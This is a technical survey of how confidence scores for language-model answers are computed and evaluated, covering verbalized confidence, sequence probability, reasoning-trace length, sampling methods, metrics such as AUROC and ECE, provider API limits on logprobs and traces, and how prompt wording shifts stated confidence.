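# Black-box uncertainty methods for language models compared with verbalized confidence and sequence probability

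## What are these confidence scores, and how are they judged?

A confidence score is a number that accompanies a language model's answer and is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so it is hard to tell them apart from the prose alone. With a usable score, the software around the model can hold back a doubtful answer, check it against an outside source, send the question to a stronger model or hand it to a person. Wang and Zhang (2026) list these uses in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. Researchers call the subject "uncertainty estimation" or "uncertainty quantification", and an uncertainty score is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

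### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text often three or four characters long, though a common word may be a single token. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D.

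Reasoning models write a long text, called the reasoning trace, before they give the final answer. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, and some providers return only a summary of it. Developers make these models by training an existing model further, either with reinforcement learning on mathematical and scientific problems or on worked solutions from another reasoning model.

### Four families of score

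Verbalized confidence is the confidence a model states when prompted, either as a whole number from 0 to 100 or as a phrase chosen from a list, which the researcher then converts into a number. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of prompt in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*. Their list has ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", and they counted "Very good chance" as 0.75, the middle of its range. The stated confidence is itself generated text, and Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual uncertainty.

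Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token in an answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its sequence probability is 0.36. Software normally adds the logarithms instead, because a product of many numbers below 1 soon becomes too small to handle. Longer answers get smaller products even when every token was likely, so many researchers take the geometric mean, which here is 0.71. Farquhar and colleagues say this correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it. Both figures describe one particular string of tokens. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of figure from the probability that the answer is correct, since a final answer can be very likely given the reasoning before it even when that reasoning is wrong.

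The simplest count taken from the reasoning trace is its length in tokens or characters, and a longer trace is read as less confident. Another is the number of forking tokens, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". These tend to appear where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy, meaning that the probability is spread over many candidates and the text could easily have gone another way. A third is the number of hedge markers, which are words and phrases of doubt such as "not sure". *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) bases its method on these markers. The two word lists overlap a lot, but forking tokens are identified by measured entropy and hedge markers by their meaning. Devic and colleagues prefer the entropy definition because they think reading "maybe" as a sign of doubt risks treating the model as a person.

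Sampling-based methods ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then compute the entropy of the groups. If four of five answers mean "Paris" and one means "Lyon", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.50. If all five mean "Paris", the entropy is 0. Each extra answer requires another run of the model.

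A black-box method uses only what a provider returns to any user, without token probabilities or internal states. Verbalized confidence is therefore also a black-box method, and Wang and Zhang classify it as one, alongside sampling. Sequence probability is not, because it needs the token probabilities. Unlike trace-based counts, verbalized confidence requires adding a request for a confidence to the prompt, so the model responds to a different prompt from the one the user wrote. Because trace-based counts don't change the prompt, an engineer can measure the length of saved traces, but can't recover confidences from them if the original prompts didn't request any.

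### Ranking: AUROC and the accuracy–coverage curve

To judge a confidence score, researchers need to know the score for each answer in a set and whether that answer was correct. They check multiple-choice answers against the answer key. For free-text answers, they often have another language model compare the answer with a reference; Wang and Zhang used GPT-5.1 for this.

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It can rank well, so that right answers tend to score above wrong ones. It can also be well calibrated, so that its values match how often the answers are right. For example, about 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 would be right.

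| Answer | Correct? | Verbalized confidence | Trace length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 95 | 400 |
| B | yes | 95 | 2,000 |
| C | yes | 90 | 700 |
| D | no | 90 | 1,800 |
| E | no | 60 | 6,000 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. It is simpler to pair each right answer with each wrong one and count how often the right one scores higher, which gives the same figure. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one.

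Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. On verbalized confidence, A and B, both at 95, beat D and E, which gives four wins. C beats E and ties with D, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or 0.917. For trace length, the shorter trace should win. A and C are shorter than both D and E, which gives four wins. B is shorter than E but, at 2,000 tokens, longer than D, so it wins one pair and loses the other. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.833. A gap of half a pair would prove nothing in practice. Devic and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from most of their datasets, and Wang and Zhang drew 500 from each of theirs.

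AUROC depends only on the order in which a score ranks the answers. Subtracting 30 points from every confidence in the table, or doubling every trace length, would not change either AUROC. This makes AUROC the natural way to compare a percentage with a token count.

A system that may decline to answer needs a slightly different measure. Evaluators rank its answers by confidence score, drop the least confident first, and measure the accuracy of the rest as they drop more. They then plot this accuracy against coverage, the share of questions still answered. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC) to summarize this plot in one number.

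| Answers kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ranked by verbalized confidence | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy, ranked by trace length | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both scores drop E first. Verbalized confidence then ties C and D. Dropping D leaves three right answers out of three, and dropping C leaves two out of three, so the table shows the average, 0.83. Trace length next drops B, a right answer, and keeps D, a wrong one. The mean of each row, which roughly approximates the area, is 0.837 for verbalized confidence and 0.803 for trace length.

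With so few answers, the result depends on how the area is calculated. *CUSP* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and stops at the last remaining answer, which would give 0.677 and 0.643 here. With hundreds of questions, the difference almost disappears. Other papers plot the error rate instead of the accuracy. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) does this and calls the area AURC, for which lower is better.

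AURAC also depends more on the model's overall accuracy than AUROC does. A score with no ranking power has a flat curve at the model's base accuracy, so an AURAC of 0.85 is impressive for a model that gets 60% of answers right but no better than random ranking for one that gets 85% right. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore reports the base accuracy beside AURAC. AURAC can also make large differences between scores look small. Across the eight scores that Pandey and colleagues compared, mean AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, while mean AURAC ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90.

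### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

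In the example, both answers at 0.95 are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. One of the two answers at 0.90 is right, so the gap is 0.40. The single answer at 0.60 is wrong, so the gap is 0.60. Weighting each gap by its share of the five answers gives 0.02 + 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.30.

That calculation puts 0.90 and 0.95 in separate bins because each bin includes its upper edge, the convention in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). If each bin includes its lower edge instead, the four highest-confidence answers share a bin with a mean confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.75, and the ECE falls to 0.26, even though the answers and confidences haven't changed. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain that researchers rarely justify their choice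 of bins. They also checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them, so users who want these figures generally have to measure them.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The five verbalized confidences score 0.237. Most of that comes from D, the wrong answer at 0.90, which contributes 0.81 to a total of 1.185 before the division by five. Giving all five answers a confidence of 0.6 would score 0.240, which is only slightly worse. The good ranking in the table barely improves the Brier score because the confidences in D and E are too high.

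The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into three parts: calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between confidence levels) and the uncertainty due to the base accuracy. A single Brier score therefore doesn't show whether a poor result comes from poor ranking or poor calibration.

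### Why a low ECE can mislead

Devic and colleagues describe two confidence scores for a model that gets 70% of its answers right. The first is 0.7 for every answer. The second is 0.6 for every right answer and 0.5 for every wrong one.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.210 |
| 0.6 for right answers, 0.5 for wrong ones | 0.43 | 1 | 0.187 |

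The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out mistakes. The other has a high ECE, 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43, yet a threshold at 0.55 would separate every error from the correct answers. No real method ranks perfectly, but some behave much like the constant score. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on grade-school science questions. The model got 89.2% right, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of only 0.068 but an AUROC of 0.509, barely better than chance. Shen explains that larger models looked better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and task in the study.

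Prompt wording can produce the same illusion. When Devic and colleagues put medical diagnosis questions to the reasoning model Skywork-OR1, confidence expressed in phrases had an ECE of 0.033 and an AUROC of 0.627. Confidence expressed in numbers had a much worse ECE, 0.208, but a better AUROC, 0.709. The phrases had clustered around the model's overall accuracy of about 63%, which kept their ECE low.

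Devic and colleagues conclude that AUROC is the most useful measure for scores of this kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense disagree in part. They find AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, since it doesn't show whether the confidence numbers mean anything. Their objection is reasonable, because a hospital that wants to act only on answers with a 95% chance of being right needs a real probability. But rescaling a score can fix its calibration, while it can't improve how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Shen proves that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUROC unchanged, along with every trade-off between coverage and error that a threshold can reach. This is a good reason to look at AUROC first.

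### Turning a trace length into a probability

Trace length is measured in tokens and doesn't correspond to any particular probability. A 2,000-token trace may be long for one model and short for another. ECE and the Brier score are undefined for trace lengths, and adding a trace length to a verbalized confidence makes sense only after both are put on a common scale.

A sample of answers already marked right or wrong can be used to convert trace length into a probability of being right. Devic and colleagues suggest isotonic regression, which here fits a step function that never rises as traces get longer. In the five-answer example, the order from shortest to longest is A, C, D, B, E, and the outcomes are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The outcome rises from D to B, which the fit doesn't allow, so the method gives both answers their average, 0.5. A and C get 1.0, and E gets 0. A new trace of 1,900 tokens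 would be given a 50% chance of being right.

On the same five answers, the new score has an ECE of exactly 0, and its AUROC rises from 0.833 to 0.917 because pooling has turned the one misordered pair into a tie. Both results are optimistic because the method has already seen these labels, so a fair test needs new answers. Pooling also leaves fewer places to set a threshold. In Shen's experiments with verbalized confidence, isotonic regression cut the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve with a slope and an offset, kept them all. With 200 labelled questions, it reduced the ECE of the small Gemma 3 1B model from 0.687 to 0.030 on the science questions. The AUROC stayed at 0.516, so the better-calibrated probabilities still barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

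Fewer labels may be enough: Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression on token-probability scores for mathematical questions was often effective with as few as 50 examples. The method needs only a score and a label for each answer, so it can also be applied to trace lengths. They also found that a map fitted on one dataset or model often worked poorly on another, and that transfer between two of them sometimes worked in only one direction. Changing the model or the kind of question will therefore probably require labeling a new sample.

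## Which scores can be computed with the access a provider gives?

Most software uses a commercial language model through an application programming interface (API), sending a prompt and receiving an answer. Verbalized confidence requires only the answer, because the model states its confidence there. The other scores depend on what else the provider returns, which varies by company and even by model.

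The table shows which scores can be computed with each type of access as of late 2026. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a self-hosted model runs on computers its user controls.

| Item | Score that uses it | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | Anthropic Claude 5 series | Google Gemini 3 series | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | Sequence probability | No | No | No | Yes |
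| Raw trace text | Forking-token and hedge-marker counts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trace summary | None directly | On request | On request | On request | Not needed |
| Reasoning-token count | Trace length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by counting the trace |
| Repeated answers | Sampling-based methods | Yes, at the default temperature | Yes, at the default temperature | Yes | Yes, at any setting |

The Google column is based on statements about the Gemini 3 series and its predecessors, so its entries may not apply to Google's newer model, Gemini 4 Argon. A developer can send that model a test request before relying on them.

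### Token log-probabilities

Computing sequence probability requires the log-probability (called a "logprob" in APIs) of every token in the answer. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6.2* to leave the logprob options out of any request to its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

Some slightly older OpenAI models still offer logprobs, but only with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the logprob options unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, and they reject logprob requests at every effort level, according to *Reasoning*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide for users of Inspect, its software for testing models.

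A developer using Terra, GPT-6 Sol or Luna can therefore get token probabilities or a reasoning trace, but not both for the same answer, so they can't add sequence probability to trace length on a single response. The sequence probability is also always for an answer the model gave without reasoning. If the developer then turns reasoning on and gets a different answer, the earlier probability doesn't apply to it.

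Even when a provider offers logprobs, it may not support every request for them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tried four OpenAI models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and got the logprob of the chosen token from all of them. Asking for two or more alternative tokens caused a server error on every model except GPT-5.1. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Sequence probability could still be computed despite these errors because it needs only the logprobs of the chosen tokens, whereas entropy at each position also needs those of the alternatives.

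Anthropic's API reference, cited here in its Spanish edition, *Crear un mensaje*, lists no logprob option among the request fields. Developers can also call Claude through OpenAI's programming library, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the corresponding response field empty, without raising an error. Inspect also drops the option for OpenAI's reasoning models, though it shows a warning before continuing. Checking the first responses for probabilities can avoid paying for a large test that returns none.

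Google's support for logprobs depends on the Gemini version. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, including values for the top alternative tokens. A year later, the developer J_Kvt reported on Google's forum that logprobs worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the newer models, and asked whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that the API was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models".

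A confidence score that relies on a provider's logprobs can suddenly stop working even if the developer changes nothing. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported getting logprobs from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro without trouble until the change, when Vertex began to reject the request. According to the user who started *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer Interactions API has no fields for logprobs.

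Self-hosting removes this dependence. Whoever runs the model can save its token probabilities for both the reasoning trace and the answer, so a self-hosted model is the only one in the table that lets a researcher compute every score for the same response.

### Repeated answers

Sampling-based methods work with every provider because any developer can send the same question several times. On many of the newest models, however, developers can no longer choose how random the answers are.

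Temperature is the usual control over how much repeated answers vary. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the candidate tokens, so answers vary more, and a temperature near zero makes the model pick the most likely token almost every time. OpenAI tells developers to omit temperature for GPT-6.2. Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward return an error for any value other than the default, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to Claude's reasoning. The same rule applies to top_p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens.

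When a provider fixes a model's temperature at the default, sampled answers still vary, so the methods can be used. But a researcher can't lower the temperature to get one most-likely answer to compare the others with, or raise it when five sampled answers are too similar. Experiments run at another temperature can't be repeated exactly on such a model.

Some APIs have a parameter, n, that lets one request return several answers to the same prompt. Anthropic's own API has no such parameter, and its compatibility endpoint accepts only n = 1, so getting five answers from Claude takes five requests.

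### Raw trace, summary and token count

A developer who asks for "the reasoning" may get the raw trace (the model's own text), a trace summary (a shorter text based on the raw trace), or only the reasoning-token count (a number in the usage report).

None of the three companies returns the raw trace from the models in the table. OpenAI says it doesn't expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers can request summaries instead, though some must first verify their organization. Google offers "thought summaries", which developers turn on in the request. According to Google's Japanese-language guide, *Gemini の思考*, each reasoning step comes back with an encrypted record, which is always present, and a summary, which can be empty.

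Anthropic says most explicitly that no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought (the trace). On Claude 5 and later models, summaries are off by default, and the reasoning part of the response contains no text. If a developer turns summaries on, a different model from the one answering the question writes them. Anthropic may also encrypt parts of the reasoning for safety reasons, leaving no readable text in those parts.

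According to *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to Claude on AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Results from the older model's traces may not hold for the newer models' summaries.

Asking the model to write out its reasoning as part of the answer would not reveal the trace it wrote before answering. Anthropic warns that several models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, may refuse a request that tries to draw out their internal reasoning this way. A model that complies would be writing a new text for the user under a changed prompt, so counting the hedge markers in that text would measure how the model explains itself.

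Users of a self-hosted model can access the raw reasoning trace, but their software has to detect where it ends. Some models, such as DeepSeek's R1, put their reasoning between tags that UK AISI's Inspect recognizes automatically. For others, users of vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, have to specify a parser that fits the model, such as the one for Qwen3. Without the right parser, the reasoning and answer can arrive as one block of text, and a count of the trace's length would include both.

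### Separating reasoning tokens from the answer

Trace length should measure the reasoning alone. Whether a developer can isolate it depends on the usage report, and companies add up their tokens in different ways. These examples come from the providers' guides and from developers' forum posts:

| Usage report | Reasoning tokens | Total given | What subtraction leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o4-mini | 192 | 214 output | 22 for the answer and hidden formatting |
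| Anthropic, own API | 312 | 348 output | 36, roughly the answer |
| Google, own API | 886 | 1,525 including the prompt | 639 for the prompt and answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI-compatible route | Not in the report | 1,725 including the prompt | 865, probably reasoning |
| Claude, OpenAI-compatible route | Always empty | Output total only | Nothing, without a separate count of the answer |

The first three reports list reasoning tokens separately, so finding the trace length requires no subtraction. Subtraction is needed only to find the length of the answer, and the result is less exact. The OpenAI example comes from *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, in which a user asked o4-mini, an older reasoning model, to say hello. The reply, "Hello, world!", should take about four tokens, but 22 remained after subtracting the reasoning tokens. OpenAI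 says generated tokens include formatting tokens that the user can't see, and these probably account for much of the difference.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the figure for Claude is a count of the raw reasoning, regardless of the summary's length. The count is the same whether or not the developer asks for a summary, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning either way. If the answer is streamed, the count comes only with the last update on the message, so a program that stops reading the stream early will miss it.

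Google Cloud also reports the count for Gemini in a separate field, but the total next to it includes the prompt. A developer who treats that total as output will overestimate the length of the answer, especially when the prompt contains a long document.

Token counts are harder to interpret through OpenAI-compatible endpoints. In *Question with "Usage" in OpenAI compatibility*, a user posted a Gemini 2.5 Pro usage report that listed 758 prompt tokens and 102 completion tokens but a total of 1,725. The other 865 are most likely reasoning tokens, though the report doesn't label them. OpenAI's own output total already includes reasoning tokens, so the same subtraction would give zero. Code that works on one company's report can therefore give wrong counts on another's, even when both use the same format.

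Claude's compatibility route returns the total number of output tokens but leaves the breakdown empty. A developer could calculate the trace length by subtracting the tokens in the visible answer from the total, or use the total as a rough estimate. The total may be good enough for multiple-choice questions, since the answers are all short. For essays, it would not distinguish long reasoning from a long answer.

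In "pro" mode, available on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, OpenAI does more work on each question and bills for the total. The resulting token count may not be the length of a single trace, so it needs a separate threshold from standard-mode counts.

### What trace-based counts still need

A developer can measure trace length without changing the prompt or seeing token probabilities, provided the usage report includes a reasoning token count. GPT-6.2 and the Claude 5 series don't return logprobs or the raw trace, but they include this count with every response, so a developer can still rank their answers by trace length. The count also depends on effort settings and on adaptive thinking, where the model decides how much to reason.

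The trace length has to come from the usage report, however, not from the text in the reasoning part of the response. With Claude Opus 5.5's default settings, that text is empty, so every answer gets a length of zero, every pair of answers ties, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. An engineer who measured the text might conclude that trace length doesn't work on Claude. With summaries turned on, the lengths would vary, but they would be the lengths of the summaries rather than of the reasoning.

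An engineer can recover trace length from past traffic only if the company kept the usage reports, and many logs contain just the question and the answer.

Counting forking tokens or hedge markers, such as "wait" or "not sure", requires the raw trace, not just its total number of tokens. A researcher can build a list of forking tokens from an open-weight model's token probabilities and reuse it with other models, but still needs their raw traces to count the tokens.

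The remaining option is to use the summary, which a separate summarizer writes from the raw trace. The summarizer may well cut a passage where the model expressed doubt, tried again and reached the same result, since the passage adds nothing to the argument. It can also introduce words of doubt that aren't in the trace. Good results on raw traces therefore don't show how well markers in summaries rank answers, which needs to be tested in separate experiments.

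OpenAI's sample summary, for example, is for a question about the capital of France. The question is described as straightforward and the answer as well known, but the summary also includes the line "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm", referring to Paris. A list of hedge markers that included "might" would count this line as a sign of doubt, although the uncertainty is only about the tone of the reply.

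## How much does verbalized confidence depend on the prompt?

The wording of a prompt that asks for confidence affects how well the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how closely it matches the model's actual accuracy. Changing the wording can improve one and worsen the other.

### Ways of asking

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced verbalized confidence in 2022, using models they had trained to state it. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues got usable probabilities from ordinary chat models by prompting alone. In 2024, Xiong, Hu and colleagues compared a range of prompts and found that the models tended to be overconfident. Many later studies reuse these prompts.

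The simplest method is to ask the model for a single number. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used Tian's prompt, which has the model write its best guess on one line and the probability that the guess is correct, from 0 to 1, on another. Software then extracts the number. Other prompts use a scale from 0 to 100. About 10% of one model's answers on one dataset had no usable score, often because a long answer reached the 32-token limit before the probability line.

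Another format has the model choose from a list of phrases. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt gives the model a question and its own earlier answer, with instructions to pick one of ten phrases without explaining. Each phrase has a probability range next to it, such as 0.3–0.4 for "Unlikely" and 0.8–0.9 for "Highly likely".

Tian's top-K prompt has the model give several candidate answers, each with its own confidence. Wang and Zhang explain that this spreads the model's belief over several answers and can reduce overconfidence. They also describe a stricter version, the verbalized probability distribution, which adds the option "None of the above" and requires the confidences to sum to 1.

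| Format | What the model might write | Confidence in "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | Paris, 80 | 0.80 |
| Phrase | Paris, "Highly likely" | 0.85 |
| Top-K, with K = 3 | Paris 70, London 30, Berlin 20 | 0.70 |
| Full distribution | Paris 0.60, London 0.25, Berlin 0.10, none of the above 0.05 | 0.60 |

A developer can ask for the answer and the confidence together, or send a second request that shows the model its answer and asks for a rating. The second request requires another call but doesn't change the user's prompt. It also works on saved answers, although the rating is then a new judgment of a finished answer.

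### Rounding and overconfidence

When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they use few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. No model used more than 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

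The rounding matters because a threshold can't separate answers that share a value. A developer who wanted to keep the half of Gemini's answers with the highest confidence couldn't pick them out, because more than half are tied at 100. In an extreme case from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), Google's Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 on over 98% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. With the ten-phrase format, its confidence still varied across the same answers.

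To test whether the models gave round numbers out of habit, Dai and Wang tried awkward scales. When the range ran from 3 to 38, multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of the confidences, although only 7 of the 36 whole numbers in that range are multiples of five. The models also followed the instructions less often, with Qwen3-30B going well outside the range on 21% of questions and GPT-5.2 on 9%. Dai and Wang think the models partly repeat numbers common in their training text, which would explain why the same few values appear whatever the scale.

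Reasoning models also round their confidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four of them, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report that the models' stated confidence, given in steps of 5%, was often above 85% even when their answers were wrong.

### Changing the scale, the format or the wording

A coarser scale might lose nothing if rounding already leaves most of a 0–100 scale unused. Dai and Wang compared five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100, and 0–20 worked best for every model. They measured "metacognitive efficiency", a ratio that is 0 when the confidences carry no information about correctness and 1 when they carry all the information available under the measure. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised it from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. Raising the bottom of the scale had a larger effect, lowering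 GPT-5.2's efficiency to 0.69 on a 60–100 scale, because the models' confidences clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

The 0–20 scale's advantage is less certain than its consistency suggests. The ratio depends on a cutoff for "high" confidence, set at 90% or 95% of the range. With the 90% cutoff, a model on a 0–10 scale has to state 10 to pass, while 95 is enough on a 0–100 scale. Some of the difference between scales may therefore come from where the round numbers fall. AUROC has no cutoff and would be a fairer comparison.

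Switching between phrases and numbers can improve AUROC while worsening ECE, or the reverse. In the earlier medical example, Skywork-OR1 had better AUROC with numbers and better ECE with phrases. When a model uses phrases, ECE also depends on the number the researcher assigns to each phrase. Devic and colleagues point out that it can change depending on whether "very likely" counts as 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99.

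Numbers don't always give a better AUROC than phrases, however. Kumaran collected both formats for the same answers from four models without reasoning, on two sets of questions. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 for phrases and from 0.51 to 0.68 for numbers. These ranges are so similar that a developer has little reason to prefer either format before trying both on their own model.

An instruction to be cautious can have a large effect on both AUROC and ECE. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to count objects. With an ordinary prompt, only half of the answers it gave with 100% confidence were right. When they told it to be very cautious and give most answers low confidence, about 90% of the answers it still gave with 100% confidence were right. AUROC rose by 29% and ECE fell by 16%. Since AUROC rose, the instruction must have lowered confidence in the wrong answers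 more than in the right ones.

Small changes of wording affect newer models much less than a command to be very cautious affected GPT-3.5. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two nearly identical requests for a confidence between 0 and 1, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. The two sets of confidences correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. These correlations are high, but roughly a quarter of the variation is still not shared, and rewording the request would probably move some answers near a threshold to the other side of it.

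Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, varied the answer prompt and the confidence prompt separately. Rewording the answer prompt hardly changed the stated confidence, with an average robustness score of 0.986. Rewording the confidence prompt changed it more, lowering the score to 0.913. Adding a list of phrases to choose from changed the stated confidence more than using a new scale or changing a few words, especially in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

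A developer should therefore fix the confidence prompt before choosing a threshold, and test the new scores separately after switching from phrases to numbers. Correcting a typo in the prompt is unlikely to matter as much.

### What the stated number may reflect

Verbalized confidence should depend on whether the answer is correct. To see what else affects it, Kim and Kang inserted answers of their own choosing into the replies of five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that the models generated only the probability. On average, confidence was just 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and it was identical in 46% of pairs.

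How an answer was written affected the models' confidence more than whether it was correct. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, Kim and Kang compared the dataset's standard form of the answer with the first alternative on its list. Both were correct, but the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence. The models also usually wrote that form themselves, so familiar wording may raise confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

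Models also tend to be more confident in their own answers. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, even though it hadn't been told which answer was its own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested authorship more directly by placing the same answer either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. Chat models were more confident when the answer appeared to be theirs. This suggests a simple experiment for developers, who can present the model's answer as someone else's and check whether the ratings improve.

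Kumaran's more general explanation is that stated confidence mostly measures how ready the model is to stand by its answer. In the experiment, a model answers a question and states its confidence. In a later request, it sees its answer again and must either commit, which shows the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain and say "I don't know". The first request doesn't mention this choice.

Across eight models, four datasets and several versions of the prompts, a model's confidence predicted whether it would later commit much better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. If the confidence were mainly an estimate of correctness, it should predict both about equally well.

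A gap like this could arise without any separate "readiness". Suppose the model forms a rough estimate of whether it is right, states it as a number, and commits whenever the number is high enough. The number would then predict the decision better than it predicts correctness, because the decision is based on the number. Kumaran tested this by removing from the phrase-based confidences everything a calibrated token probability could account for. What remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49.

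That result is strong evidence for the models without reasoning, where the token probability was the best available guide to correctness. It is weaker evidence for the reasoning models, because the probability of a single answer token does not capture most of the doubt in a long trace. Kumaran also trained a simple classifier on Gemma 4's internal activations from just after it had answered. The classifier predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

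The models abstained more often when their answers were wrong than when they were right, so abstention is somewhat useful as a warning of errors. But a threshold on stated confidence may mostly filter out answers the model would have withheld anyway if the prompt had allowed "I don't know". A developer could compare the threshold with a prompt that allows abstention before building anything more elaborate.

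### Does reasoning first make the number better?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue that a model has no ready-made confidence to report and can give a useful one only after exploring other possible answers. They tested DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, on 270 questions. They made it reason for a fixed number of tokens, cutting it off at the limit and adding the word "Wait," if it was about to stop earlier. It then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

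With no reasoning, the AUROC was 0.56. Allowing 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.80. Average confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong answers dropped to about 80%.

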